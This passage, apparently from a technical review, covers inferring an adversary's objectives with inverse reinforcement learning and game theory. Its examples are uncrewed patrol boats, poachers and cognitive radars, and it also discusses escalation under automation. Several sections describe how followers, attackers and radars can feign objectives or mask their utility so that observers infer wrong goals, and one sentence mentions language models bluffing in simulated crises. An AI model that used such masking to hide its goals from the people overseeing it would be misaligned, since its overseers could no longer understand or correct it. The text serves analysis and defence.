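One response to this ambiguity is to estimate every payoff table that could explain what two players did, as Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026) do in *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*. Their procedure counts how often each player takes each action, treats those frequencies as the players' strategies, and keeps every table for which those strategies form an equilibrium. The equilibrium conditions are linear inequalities, so a computer can check any candidate table quickly. A table of zeros always satisfies them, as in the single-agent case.

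Rare actions make a player's objectives harder to infer. At equilibrium, an action the player never takes only has to be no better than the ones it does take. An action it takes even once in a thousand times must be exactly as good as the others it takes, or the player would drop it. A boat that never crosses the line may therefore have a very strong reason not to, while one that crosses once in a thousand trips must be indifferent between crossing and not crossing. By the same calculation as for approaches without a shot, observers need about 3,000 trips to tell the two apart with 95 per cent confidence. Barbara and colleagues prove that no fixed number of observations is enough in general, because the action could always be rarer still.

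The problem is easier if the analyst assumes that the players are only roughly at equilibrium, within a tolerance α of their best responses. The number of observations needed then grows in proportion to 1/(ε²α), where ε is the error the analyst will accept in the payoffs. Halving ε requires four times as many observations. Halving α requires twice as many, so an analyst who assumes an adversary plays almost perfectly needs far more data.

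A planner can use the feasible set to test a policy against every payoff table in it. If the forecasts agree, the ambiguity does no harm. If they differ, the planner knows which assumption the policy depends on. In the channel game, if the navy always patrols north, the boat goes north either 62 or 38 per cent of the time, depending on the table. If the navy alternates, the boat goes north 50 per cent of the time under both tables, so a cautious navy might keep alternating. The planner can also use the set to choose what to try next, since the forecasts differ most for a patrol that always goes the same way.

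Outside knowledge, such as knowing that the game is symmetric, can shrink the set. When a computation needs one payoff table, the analyst can choose a representative, such as one near the middle of the set, but that choice is a convention, like the widest-margin rule in ordinary IRL. Barbara and colleagues also cite a warning from Freihaut and Ramponi that a game with slightly wrong payoffs may have equilibria that the real game lacks, and a policy trained on them can do arbitrarily badly.

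A stronger assumption can sometimes narrow the set to one answer. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (Liao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the game is zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss, and that both players choose by the softmax formula. If the players have *m* and *n* actions, their observed frequencies give *m* + *n* − 2 linear equations. With 23 actions each, that makes 44 equations for a table of 529 payoffs. The answer can be unique only if the payoffs are weighted sums of at most 44 known features and enough of the equations are independent. When too few are independent, Liao and colleagues return a set. At sea, assuming a zero-sum game would mean assuming that the boat is hostile, which is what the neighbour most needs to find out.

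### Learning by probing

Bergerault and colleagues instead let the leader deliberately change its posture. If the neighbour patrols only the northern channel for a while, a shadowing boat will appear there more often and an evading boat less often. Each posture gives the leader a different equation, much as seeing an agent in several environments helps with single-agent IRL.

Their algorithm assumes that the follower's reward is a weighted sum of *d* known features, and it has to find the weights. It begins with a warm-up, in which the leader tries a range of postures worked out beforehand. After that it repeats a cycle:

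1. Find the weights that make all the responses so far most probable.
2. Work out which posture should teach the most about the weights that are still uncertain.
3. Adopt that posture, record one response and start again.

The second step uses Fisher information to measure learning, which describes how sharply the probability of a response depends on the unknown weights. After *K* interactions, the leader's loss is at most of order *d*/√*K*, ignoring logarithmic factors.

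No method can make the loss shrink faster with *K*. To prove this, Bergerault and colleagues constructed a game in which only one of *d* postures makes the follower more likely to do what the leader wants, and only slightly. The leader has to divide its trials among all *d* postures. In the worst case its average loss is then at least

(1/44) *R*max √(*d*/*K*)

*R*max is the largest reward the leader can get, and the result holds when *d* is at least 32 and *K* is at least 4*d*. With 32 postures and 128 trials, the guaranteed minimum loss is only about 1.1 per cent of *R*max. The rate at which this minimum falls matters more than its size, because the leader needs four times as many trials to halve it.

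A very decisive follower makes fewer mistakes, and mistakes are informative, as *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (2022) had already pointed out. Its objectives therefore take longer to learn, and the warm-up that the proof requires grows exponentially with η. This means the objectives of a well-engineered boat may be harder to infer than those of a sloppy one.

Bergerault and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated game between rangers and poachers in Lobéké National Park in Cameroon. Other researchers had built the game from recorded elephant movements. It represents the park as a 5 × 5 grid with 23 accessible cells. The rangers choose among 23 patrol schedules, each ten steps long, and the poacher picks a cell. The poacher's reward is the value of that cell, reduced by up to two-thirds according to how much of it the patrol covers. The algorithm received the list of features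 that could matter but not their weights.

The researchers gave the algorithm up to 1,600 poacher actions and repeated the experiment with 50 random seeds. It roughly matched or beat every method they compared it with, including some that learned from an already solved equilibrium. On the original task, its lead over the best of those was small. It had a clearer advantage when the rangers' aims changed and they had to plan new patrols from the same estimate of the poacher's reward. In a separate artificial game, only one of the leader's actions affected the follower's reward. The algorithm found that action quickly, while leaders that chose postures at random did worse as the number of useless actions grew.

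These results come from favourable conditions. The simulated poacher followed the softmax formula exactly, had only three unknown weights, knew the patrol policy, and responded to it without remembering earlier patrols. It also never tried to influence what the rangers learned. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* (2026) used a somewhat more hostile setting, in which two cooperating agents had to keep an adversary from finding a target. The agents gradually learned the adversary's goal by interacting with it, and their rewards approached those of agents trained by standard multi-agent methods. Two of the other inverse methods in the comparison did not reach similar rewards. But the adversary in that game was the side that lacked information, and it had no secret objective to protect.

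### Followers that give false answers

A follower that knows it is being probed can act as if it had a different objective. Suppose the boat's real objective is to reach the cable in the southern channel without a patrol nearby. While the neighbour is probing, the boat follows the patrol wherever it goes. The neighbour concludes that the boat is a shadowing boat and patrols north every day to draw it away from the cable, which leaves the southern channel unpatrolled.

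*Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019) studies followers that consistently behave as if they had another type's payoffs. The leader then learns the best policy against the imitated type instead of the real follower. In *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020) showed that in several versions of the problem the follower can always compute false payoffs that are optimal or nearly optimal for it. More probing does not solve the problem, because the follower's false answers are consistent with one another.

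Deception can also work against an opponent that only watches. *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2026) considers opponents that keep a tally of a player's past actions and respond as if the future will be similar. It defines the deception bonus as the difference between what the player earns from the best deceptive sequence and from the best mixture of actions it could announce in advance. Random choice alone does not count as deception here, since an opponent can know the odds and still be unable to predict the next move. In one game, a player that alternates between two moves wins a point about every second round, while the best announced mixture earns nothing.

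The bonus can be arbitrarily large, but in some games it is zero, for example when one of the opponent's actions is best whatever the other player does. If the neighbour could protect the cable equally well against shadowing and evading boats, it would not matter which kind the boat pretended to be. Ahmadi and colleagues also proved that finding the best deceptive sequence is computationally hard in general, even approximately, although it is manageable when the game is small or the opponent's memory is short.

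Designers can build a system to mislead observers who use inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025) gives methods for making an observer infer any wrong reward function, infer a particular wrong one, or remain unsure between two. Other researchers have studied similar masking in simulated radars, and bluffing by language models in simulated crises.

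### The price of hiding

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Non-Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built concealment into the inference problem. Their model is a zero-sum game between an attacker and a defender. At the start, chance selects the attacker's objective θ from a known list, and only the attacker learns which one it is. At each stage both sides act at the same moment and then see each other's actions and the new state, but neither sees the rewards. If the defender knew the attacker's strategy π, it could update its belief *b* after seeing action *a* in state *s*:

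*b*′(θ) = π(*a* | *s*, θ) *b*(θ) / Σ_θ′ π(*a* | *s*, θ′) *b*(θ′)

Suppose a network defender thinks an intruder is equally likely to want payment data or to want to stop the machinery. A data thief would attack the billing server 80 per cent of the time and a saboteur 20 per cent. After one attempt on that server, the defender's belief that the intruder is a data thief rises from 50 to 80 per cent. If both would attack it half the time, the belief would stay at 50 per cent. An attacker can therefore hide its objective by mixing its actions in the same proportions whatever that objective is, but it then spends part of its effort on targets it cares less about.

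Zhang and colleagues illustrate the model with a thief and a guard, who each go to either a museum or a gallery on two successive nights. The thief gets 2/3 from an unguarded museum, 1/3 from an unguarded gallery, and half as much on average if the guard is there. A guard who relies on records from when the thief preferred the gallery guards the gallery both nights and loses 2/3 each time. A guard who learns during the game tosses a coin on the first night, sees the thief go to the museum, and guards the museum on the second. This guard loses 5/6 in total on average, compared with 4/3 for the first.

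But this second guard assumes that the thief's first visit shows which target the thief prefers. By starting at the gallery, the thief earns less on the first night but finds the museum unguarded on the second, for a total of 11/12. A better guard would allow for bluffing. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of thief, one preferring the museum and the other the gallery by the same margin. In equilibrium, both kinds choose their first target by tossing a coin, so the guard learns nothing about their preference from the first visit. On the second night, the thief goes to the preferred target, and the guard protects the first night's target with probability 7/8.

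| Thief's first visit | Guard's method | First night | Second night | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Museum | Relies on old records | 2/3 | 2/3 | 4/3 |
| Museum | Believes the first visit | 1/2 | 1/3 | 5/6 |
| Gallery, as a bluff | Believes the first visit | 1/4 | 2/3 | 11/12 |
| Chosen by coin toss | Allows for bluffing | 3/8 | 1/2 | 7/8 |

Compared with going straight to the museum, the thief who hides by coin toss loses 1/8 on the first night and gains 1/6 on the second. The advantage is small, and it depends on there being a second night on which to use the secret.

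The defender also cannot apply the formula for updating beliefs, because it requires the attacker's strategy, which the defender does not know. Zhang and colleagues address this with a second, related game, in which the defender keeps one number for each possible objective and revises those numbers using only the actions and states it has seen. These numbers are enough to compute the defender's equilibrium strategy, so it can defend well without deciding which objective is most likely.

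Zhang and colleagues tested the approach on randomly generated computer networks with 6 to 10 nodes, using 20 networks of each size and ten possible attacker objectives. Attackers earned less against the adaptive defender than against one that had inferred an objective from past attacks. Zhang and colleagues say the adaptive defender did better because an attacker "can only deceive for so long" before it has to pursue its real objective. But the comparison favoured the adaptive defender, since the current attacker's objective generally differed from the one behind the past attacks. The result is therefore better evidence of the danger of outdated inferences than of how well the method sees through deception.

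How long that is depends on the game. The theory goes back to reports that the mathematicians Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler wrote for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in the 1960s, according to *On repeated zero-sum games with incomplete information and asymptotically bounded values* (2015). Their main theorem, as given in *Approachability of Convex Sets in Games with Partial Monitoring* (2011), concerns a zero-sum game repeated for ever in which only one player knows the true payoffs:

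*v*∞(*p*) = Cav(*u*)(*p*)

Here *p* is the uninformed player's initial belief, and *v*∞ is what the informed player can secure per round in the long run. The function *u*(*p*) is what the informed player could secure by acting as if it had no private information. Cav(*u*) is the lowest concave curve on or above *u*. Where Cav(*u*) is above *u*, the informed player does better by revealing part of its private information.

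For the thief, *u* has no dips. It is 3/8 when the guard thinks the two kinds of thief equally likely, and 1/3 when the guard is certain which kind it is. Over a very long series of nights, the thief therefore does best by tossing a coin every night and never showing a preference. If the series has a known end, the thief can wait until the last night to act on the preference. This is discouraging for someone observing patrols at sea, because an operator with a hidden objective may choose to run years of unrevealing patrols. Still, the operator must give up most of the benefit of that objective while hiding it.

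### When a probe looks like an attack

Probing can reveal what passive observation cannot, but the boat's operator sees only the change in the neighbour's behaviour. A patrol that suddenly moves up to the line might be an experiment or preparation for an attack. The neighbour likewise had to consider whether the boat's first approach was a feint.

The mathematics of probing makes this worse. When the follower has two possible responses, the Fisher information contains the factor *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of one of them. Other things being equal, a posture that makes both responses equally likely yields about 25 times as much information as one that draws the same response 99 per cent of the time. If the two responses are holding fire and shooting, an algorithm that seeks information will tend to choose approaches that it estimates have an even chance of drawing fire. Bergerault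 and colleagues' algorithm scores the leader only on its final policy, so a bad response along the way doesn't lower the score. This may be acceptable for simulated patrols in a park, but a navy would also have to account for the risk of each probe.

A navy could limit itself to mild probes, such as slower approaches or a patrol that stops well short of the line. It would then have to extrapolate to dangerous situations, which the weighted-sum assumption allows. If the boat's reward changes steadily with distance and speed, its responses at 500 metres help predict what it will do at 300. But mild probes would never trigger the 300-metre firing rule imagined earlier, so they would not reveal it.

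## Theory: how a misread objective leads to escalation

Suppose the neighbour moves its patrol up to the line as a probe, and the boat's operator, fearing an attack, sends more boats. The neighbour knows it meant no harm, so it takes the extra boats as a sign that the other side was always hostile. The probe has produced all the evidence each side now has of the other's hostility.

The last step is easy to take. Jervis (1988) argues in *War and Misperception* that governments with peaceful intentions tend to assume others know they are peaceful. In the Korean case described earlier, Secretary of State Dean Acheson believed that China understood the United States was no threat and so would not intervene. When China did intervene, American leaders decided that only unremitting hostility could explain it. They had not considered their own advance as a cause, and so mistook a response to it for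 a fixed objective.

### When an alarm is enough to fire

Suppose 1 per cent of approaches to a patrol boat are attacks. The boat's warning software raises an alarm in 95 per cent of attacks and in 5 per cent of harmless approaches. In 10,000 approaches, the 100 attacks set off 95 alarms and the 9,900 harmless approaches set off 495. Only 95 of the 590 alarms are real, so when an alarm sounds, the chance of an attack is about 16 per cent.

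Whether the boat should fire depends on what each mistake would cost. The economist Thomas Schelling, in Schelling (1980), compares the odds of an attack with the ratio of two costs. If *p* is the probability of attack, striking first is the better choice when

*p* / (1 − *p*) > cost of attacking wrongly / cost of wrongly failing to attack

If being hit is ten times worse than firing wrongly, the right-hand side is 1/10 and the threshold for *p* is 1/11, or about 9 per cent. After an alarm, *p* is 16 per cent, so a system that minimises expected loss will fire, even though the contact is harmless about five times in six.

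The system is doing well by its own measure. If a wrong shot counts as 1 unit of harm and being hit counts as 10, never firing results in 1,000 units over the 10,000 approaches. Firing at every alarm results in 545, from 495 wrong shots and five missed attacks. But those 495 shots hit vessels that meant no harm, and the calculation leaves out any retaliation by their owners. If retaliation makes a wrong shot so much worse that being hit is less than about 5.2 times as bad, the boat should hold its fire.

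Misreading the other side's objective affects the result by distorting the operator's estimate of how likely an attack is, which was 1 per cent in this example. If the estimate had been 0.1 per cent, the same alarm would have meant a less than 2 per cent chance of an attack, and the boat would not have fired. Past encounters may not show which estimate is right because, as calculated earlier, even 30 approaches without a shot are compatible with a 9.5 per cent risk of one on each approach.

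### Reciprocal fear

So far only one side has feared an attack. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether two rational players could frighten each other into a fight that neither wanted. In the book's version, a householder with a gun comes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but either may shoot for fear that the other is about to. It seems that a small initial danger should grow as each considers what the other is thinking.

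In Schelling's first model, a misread objective does not lead to escalation. Peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, being surprised −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0. Each side also has a known probability of attacking when it should not, through error or irrationality. If that probability is 20 per cent for both, a policy of holding back is worth 0.64 and attacking is worth 0.4, so both hold back. But if the probability for one side passes 50 per cent, the other side does better by attacking, and the first side knows this and attacks too. The chance of war is therefore either what the errors alone would produce or 100 per cent.

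Fear builds up gradually if it changes how likely each side is to fire by mistake. In Schelling's example of an armed householder facing an armed burglar, the householder's nervousness makes the burglar nervous, and each becomes more likely to shoot. Schelling found that a warning system, which he calls "the rational, mechanical counterpart of our nervousness", can have the same effect without any emotion. For a given budget, a system that misses fewer attacks will generally raise more false alarms. When an attack seems more likely, it makes sense to accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer attacks. But this makes the other side less safe, so it adjusts its own system in the same way.

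In the patrol-boat example, this can happen quickly. Suppose both sides' boats fire at every alarm, and so fire in 5 per cent of harmless encounters. Each boat's risk of coming under fire then rises from 1 per cent to about 6, and an alarm means a 55 per cent chance of attack. To justify a shot, a warning sign now has to be only 1.6 times as likely in an attack as in a harmless approach, down from about ten times. If one operator responds by making the alarm more sensitive, and its false-alarm rate passes about 8 per cent, the other boat's risk exceeds 1/11 before its own alarm has sounded, so under the firing rule it should shoot on sight.

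In Schelling's model, the adjustments can also settle before they reach that point. Even then, both sides would be safer if they agreed to make their systems less sensitive. But neither could easily check that the other had complied, because the sensitivity depends partly on instructions for interpreting the evidence, which on an uncrewed boat may be a single number in the software.

### Whether to reassure or deter

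Jervis describes two models of how misjudging an adversary's intentions can lead to war. In the spiral model, two states could settle their differences, but each exaggerates the other's hostility and relies on threats, which confirm the other's fears. In the deterrence model, an aggressive state underestimates its opponents' willingness to fight, and their concessions encourage it. The spiral model is associated with the First World War and the deterrence model with the Second, although Jervis thinks neither war fits its model closely.

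The two models call for opposite policies:

| What the boat's owner wants | If the neighbour stands firm | If the neighbour makes concessions |
|---|---|---|
| To be safe from the neighbour | The owner feels threatened and sends more boats | Tension eases |
| To control the water beyond the line | The owner holds back | The owner asks for more |

Jervis therefore sees the argument between supporters of the two models as mostly a disagreement about what the other state wants.

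Baliga and Sjöström (2009), in *Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty*, captured both cases in one formula. Each side chooses to act aggressively or peacefully. Let *h* be what a side gains from aggression in itself, which may be negative. Let *c* be the cost of a clash when both are aggressive, and *d* the cost of being peaceful when the other side is aggressive. If the other side will be aggressive with probability *q*, the advantage of aggression over peace is

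*h* + (*d* − *c*)*q*

For a fearful state, being caught unprepared is worse than a clash. With *h* = −2, *d* = 10 and *c* = 4, for example, the advantage is −2 + 6*q*, so the state is aggressive when *q* is above one third. For an opportunistic state, a clash is the worse outcome. With *h* = 2, *d* = 4 and *c* = 10, the advantage is 2 − 6*q*, so the state is aggressive only when *q* is below one third. A show of force by the neighbour that raises *q* from 20 to 50 per cent therefore makes the fearful state attack and the opportunistic state back down.

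Mistrust can also spread when almost nobody is aggressive. In *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004), two governments decide at the same time whether to buy new weapons. Nearly every government would prefer that neither armed, but would arm if it expected the other to. Each knows its own cost of arming but not the other's. Suppose these costs are spread evenly between 0 and 8, being unarmed against an armed rival means a loss of 10, and having new weapons when the rival has none brings a gain of 0.08. Only the 1 per cent of governments with costs below 0.08 would arm whatever the other did.

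The 1 per cent chance of facing such a government is enough to make others with low costs arm as well, which raises the share that arms to 2.2 per cent. That persuades governments with slightly higher costs, and after 14 rounds of this reasoning every government arms. The process can stop early if low-cost governments are rare enough. Making the preferences of just one of the two governments common knowledge would prevent it. Baliga and Sjöström found that talks can also help when the problem is doubt about motives, but not when it is a faulty warning system.

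Jervis judges that states overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it, partly because threats attract more attention than cooperation. This is a reason to favour reassurance when the evidence is balanced. But growing hostility does not prove that the two sides have misunderstood each other. The United States and Japan exchanged increasingly serious threats before Pearl Harbor, and in Jervis's view these mostly revealed that their goals were incompatible. Jervis recommends combining firmness with reassurance, so that a wrong guess about the other side is not disastrous, but admits that nobody has fully worked out how to do this.

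### Speed, copies and untested combinations

Automation may make aggression driven by fear more common. *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2019) models a territorial dispute and finds that fear drives aggression when conflict would do the two sides little harm and moving first brings a large advantage. Fast uncrewed boats could plausibly create both conditions, since no crew is at risk and the first shot may decide the fight.

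A state facing weapons that decide at machine speed may feel pressure to strike before it loses the ability to, according to RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020). Its leaders may also have no time to exchange messages or consider diplomacy. At 40 knots, a boat covers 500 metres in about 24 seconds, hardly enough time for an officer to consult a superior.

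Time is valuable because it allows a second look. Suppose the patrol boat could check each alarm with a separate sensor that was just as accurate and made independent errors. If it fired only when both sensors gave a warning, wrong shots would fall from 495 to about 25, while missed attacks would rise from five to about ten. The total harm would fall from 545 to about 122. Waiting would still do less harm than firing on the first warning as long as fewer than about 47 per cent of the attacks that both sensors detected landed during the check. A person can provide the second look, but human review can also fail, and air-defence crews have shot down airliners by mistake.

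A second copy of the same program, fed the same data, adds nothing, because it repeats the first copy's errors. Copies can also make a mistake look coordinated. If ten officers each have an independent 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, there is about a 40 per cent chance that at least one will fire wrongly, but almost no chance that all ten will. If ten boats run identical software and receive the same misleading signal, there is only a 5 per cent chance of any wrong shot, but if one boat fires, all ten do. The neighbour could easily think the boats had been ordered to fire, as it could when boats turn together.

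Rules that work well separately can also combine badly. In RAND's example, a commander slows operations to signal restraint, and the other side's weapons, programmed to exploit every opportunity, respond by advancing. Testing can only partly reduce this risk. Leys (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, points out that both sides keep replacing their systems, so what they learn from one encounter may not apply to the next generation. A perfectly predictable weapon would cause fewer surprises but would also be easier to defeat.

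Automated systems already react to one another at speed in financial markets. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. Leys notes that critics have blamed such crashes on trading algorithms getting locked into rounds of selling too fast for people to follow. This supports the worry about untested combinations, because such a loop can occur even when no program is faulty or hostile.

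The comparison with war is limited, though. Trading programs can react to prices without working out what anyone else wants, so a crash can happen without a misread objective. Exchanges can also halt trading and cancel trades, and they cancelled some of the most extreme trades that day. Nobody has that authority over two rival navies, and a sinking can't be reversed. The recovery in prices is therefore poor evidence that military escalation would stop by itself.

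### Could machines steady a crisis?

Some analysts expect automation to help. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that systems which reduce uncertainty about an adversary are likely to support deterrence. Wars are rare, so a model trained on past crises would tend to treat an increase in surveillance as routine unless a person intervened. In a 2023 CSIS exercise, a rival's AI capabilities had no significant effect on players' strategies. In the firing calculation, a low starting estimate can prevent the boat from firing. At 0.1 per cent, one alarm is not enough if being hit is ten times worse than firing wrongly. But if the boat is protecting a ship with a large crew, its designers might treat being hit as 100 times worse, and it would then fire on the same evidence.

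A program with fixed settings also will not become more likely to shoot because the other side looks nervous, so it avoids the spiral between the householder and the burglar. It loses this advantage if operators make the alarm more sensitive whenever tension rises, as Schelling's rational players do. With the setting fixed, however, the program would miss more attacks if the danger turned out to be real.

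Losing an uncrewed boat kills no one, which may be the best reason to expect restraint. If being hit is only twice as bad as firing wrongly, the threshold for firing rises to a one-in-three chance of attack. An alarm that implies a 16 per cent chance then no longer justifies a shot, and the boat can wait to find out more. But if the approaching vessel also seems to be uncrewed, firing wrongly does less harm too, and the threshold may fall again.

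The public may react less strongly to the loss of a machine than to a death, because destroyed machines, as Leys puts it, "do not have grieving families". In one of Leys's scenarios, an uncrewed US aircraft rams a Chinese drone that has come too close to a crewed jet. Both governments are under less pressure to retaliate than if a pilot had died, but both send more uncrewed patrols. Leys concludes that such crises may become more frequent but less dangerous.

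Leys also suggests that governments wanting to avoid escalation could agree to treat a shot as a malfunction, even if nobody could establish whether it was one. That would work only if the side that was hit wanted to avoid a fight, and its leaders might still hold the weapon's owner responsible. An owner who had ordered the attack could also claim a malfunction.

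## Simulation experiments: recovering the goals of radars and attackers

The firing calculations took the neighbour's estimate of the boat's intentions as given. In simulations, researchers can test how good such estimates can be by writing an adversary's objective themselves, hiding it from a program and checking whether the program recovers it. Many of these experiments concern radar. A radar must transmit to detect anything, so any vessel or aircraft it points at can measure part of the radar's behaviour.

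A cognitive radar adapts to what it detects, whereas a conventional radar may sweep the sky on a fixed schedule. For example, a cognitive radar may hold its beam longer on some targets than on others, or change its waveform, the shape of the pulses it sends. If the patrol boat carried a cognitive radar, the neighbour could try to learn from the beam which contacts the boat prioritises.

### Probing a radar with manoeuvres

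In *Identifying Cognitive Radars*, Krishnamurthy, Angley and colleagues (2020) imagine a side that flies several drones near an enemy radar and varies how they manoeuvre. Each set of manoeuvres is a probe. Every drone carries a detector that estimates the share of time the radar spends on it, and those shares are the response. Ordinary IRL assumes that the agent has a reward function and is used to recover it, whereas Krishnamurthy and colleagues first test whether any utility function could explain the responses. A utility function scores each response, much as a reward function does, but for a single choice instead of a long sequence.

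The test comes from economics. An economist who knows each week's prices and what a shopper bought on a fixed budget can check whether the purchases fit any stable set of preferences. In the radar version, the price of watching a drone is the precision that the radar's tracking software calculates for its estimate of the drone's position before taking a measurement. The price is higher when the drone flies steadily than when it flies erratically, so the drone operators set the prices by choosing how to fly.

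With two drones, a probe is a pair of prices α and a response is a pair of time shares β. (In earlier sections, β stood for a discount factor and for an agent's reliability.) The radar's budget is

α(1)β(1) + α(2)β(2) ≤ 1

The 1 is arbitrary, because rescaling the budget does not affect the test.

Suppose the first probe is α₁ = (2, 1) and the radar responds with β₁ = (0.4, 0.2), which uses 2 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.2 = 1 unit of its budget. The second probe is α₂ = (1, 2), and the response β₂ = (0.2, 0.4) also uses 1 unit. Under the first probe, β₂ would have used only 0.8, leaving enough budget to watch both drones for longer. A radar that prefers more watching to less must therefore value β₁ above β₂. But β₁ would have used only 0.8 under the second probe, so the radar must also value β₂ above β₁. No utility function that increases with watching time fits both rankings.

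Now suppose the responses are β₁ = (0.2, 0.6) and β₂ = (0.6, 0.2). Each costs 1 at the prices where the radar chose it and 1.4 at the other prices. Each response was therefore over budget when the radar chose the other, so the choices don't conflict. One utility function that fits is the smaller of 2β(1) + β(2) and β(1) + 2β(2). Its maximum under either budget is 1, which both responses reach.

The economist Sydney Afriat extended this reasoning to any number of observations in 1967. Some utility function that prefers more to less explains the record if, and only if, there are numbers φ and positive numbers λ, one of each for every probe, such that for every pair of probes *k* and *s*

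φ*ₛ* − φ*ₖ* ≤ λ*ₖ* α*ₖ* · (β*ₛ* − β*ₖ*)

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Each φ can be read as the utility of a response, and each λ as the value of a little more budget. For the contradictory pair, the two conditions are φ₂ − φ₁ ≤ −0.2λ₁ and φ₁ − φ₂ ≤ −0.2λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −0.2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible when both λs are positive. For the consistent pair, −0.2 becomes 0.4 and there are many solutions. If both λs are 1, φ₂ can be anything from 0.4 below φ₁ to 0.4 above it, so we cannot tell from the record which response the radar values more.

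The observer can still use this whole set of solutions to forecast the next response, as Krishnamurthy recommends. Suppose both prices are 1.25 in a third probe. The budget then allows a total time share of 0.8, of which drone 1 could get anything from 0 to 0.8. But a share below 0.2 would contradict the first response, and a share above 0.6 would contradict the second. The two observations therefore halve the range of possible responses, though they don't identify the utility function.

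In one of Krishnamurthy and colleagues' simulations, the radar chose how accurately to measure two aspects of a target's motion, under a budget of the same form. They sent it 50 random probes and repeated this with three different utility functions. The radar's responses passed the test every time, while random responses failed with high probability.

A radar can pass the test without computing a utility. An engineer might program it to spend half its budget on each of the two drones, whatever the prices. That rule passes because it always makes the product of the two time shares as large as the budget allows, even though the software never calculates that product. A radar that fails might have no stable purpose, or its operator might have changed its priorities between probes.

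Some probes cannot test anything. If the second pair of prices is double the first, the radar's two responses can never conflict, because every response available at the higher prices was already available at the lower ones. The drones have to change their relative prices, for example by having one fly more erratically while the other flies more steadily.

### Noisy measurements

Real detectors would measure the radar's time shares with some error, and a small error can create or hide a contradiction. Krishnamurthy and colleagues therefore add slack to Afriat's conditions and calculate the smallest amount that makes them solvable. They then simulate the measurement noise many times to see how much slack noise alone could require. If fewer than 5 per cent of the simulations require at least as much slack as the observed data, they conclude that the radar is not maximising a utility.

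The contradictory pair above needs a slack of 0.2. If the measurement errors in the time shares have a standard deviation of 0.01, noise alone would almost never require that much, so the contradiction is real. If the standard deviation is 0.1, noise alone would require it about half the time, so the test would accept the radar as a maximiser even though its measured responses contradict each other.

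The test can wrongly reject a radar that maximises a utility or wrongly accept one that does not. Krishnamurthy and colleagues proved that wrong rejections happen at most 5 per cent of the time at this setting. They have no such guarantee for wrong acceptances, whose rate depends on the probes. In a simulation with three targets, 20 random probes and a noise level of 0.1, the test accepted every radar that had no stable utility.

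A search program then adjusted the probes. At each step it tried shifting all of them at once in a random direction and in the opposite direction, then moved them towards whichever version produced fewer wrong acceptances. After 200 steps the rate of wrong acceptances had fallen from 100 per cent to about 20 per cent.

A pass with the improved probes is much stronger evidence that a radar is a maximiser. Suppose an analyst initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the radar is a maximiser, and that a maximiser passes 95 per cent of the time. A pass with random probes should leave the probability at about 50 per cent, while a pass with the improved probes should raise it to 83 per cent.

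Both figures come from favourable conditions. The program estimated each error rate from 100 simulated trials, and running that many with real drones would take a very long time. The radars it learned to reject had preferences that changed at random. A radar with two settled modes, such as searching and tracking, might be harder to classify.

### Radars that hide their utility

Krishnamurthy and colleagues assumed that the radar gives its best response to every probe, but pointed out that a radar aware of the probing might deliberately respond differently. Two years later, in *How can a Radar Mask its Cognition?*, Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry (2022) worked out how it could do so. They call their approach inverse IRL because it starts from the observer's method and works backwards to the responses that would defeat it.

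The radar exploits the fact that the observer recovers a set of possible utility functions. An observer who needs a single estimate will usually choose one that satisfies Afriat's conditions by a wide margin. The radar therefore looks for responses under which its true utility barely satisfies them. Among these, it picks the ones that reduce its performance least.

The two-drone example shows why a radar can hide its utility with little loss of performance. Suppose the radar's true utility is √β(1) + √β(2), so extra time on a drone is worth less the longer the radar already watches it. The table shows the radar's best responses to the prices (2, 1) and (1, 2), followed by two ways of hiding its utility.

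| Response to (2, 1) | Response to (1, 2) | Cost of each at the other's prices | Utility lost | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.17, 0.67) | (0.67, 0.17) | 1.50 | None | Passes easily |
| (0.30, 0.40) | (0.40, 0.30) | 1.10 | 3.6% | Passes narrowly |
| (0.35, 0.30) | (0.30, 0.35) | 0.95 | 7.0% | Fails: no utility fits |

The radar gets most of the way to a contradiction by giving up 3.6 per cent of its utility, and if it gives up 7 per cent it can make the observer conclude that it has no utility function. Small departures from the best response lose little utility because utility is nearly flat around its maximum. The radar's responses to the two probes also become more alike as it hides, and a radar that did the same thing whatever the drones did would reveal nothing about its preferences.

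Pattanayak and colleagues ran larger simulations with 50 probes and four-part responses. The more the radar hid, the more performance it lost, and the size of the loss depended heavily on the utility function. A radar whose utility was a sum of squares had to deviate from its best responses only about a tenth as much as one whose utility was a sum of square roots. They conclude that small losses are enough to confuse an observer considerably. However, the losses are in units of utility, which give little indication of how many metres of tracking error the radar would have to accept.

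The simulations also tested masking against an observer who has noisy measurements and uses the statistical test described above. The radar chooses responses that make its own utility likely to fail this test. The 5 per cent limit on wrong rejections does not protect the observer, because it applies only to radars that are maximising their utility, and a masking radar is not. The radar had to deviate further to fool an observer who set a lower limit. When hiding was the radar's only objective, it gave a constant response.

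For this kind of masking, the radar has to know which method the observer uses and, in the noisy case, how large the observer's measurement errors are. It also receives all the probes at once and works out its responses together. A radar tracking real drones would have to choose its first response before seeing the later manoeuvres.

Pattanayak and colleagues also assume that the observer does not expect masking. They leave the case of an observer who does expect it to future work. They suggest treating that case as a Stackelberg game in which the observer moves first, but warn that such a game may have no single stable solution.

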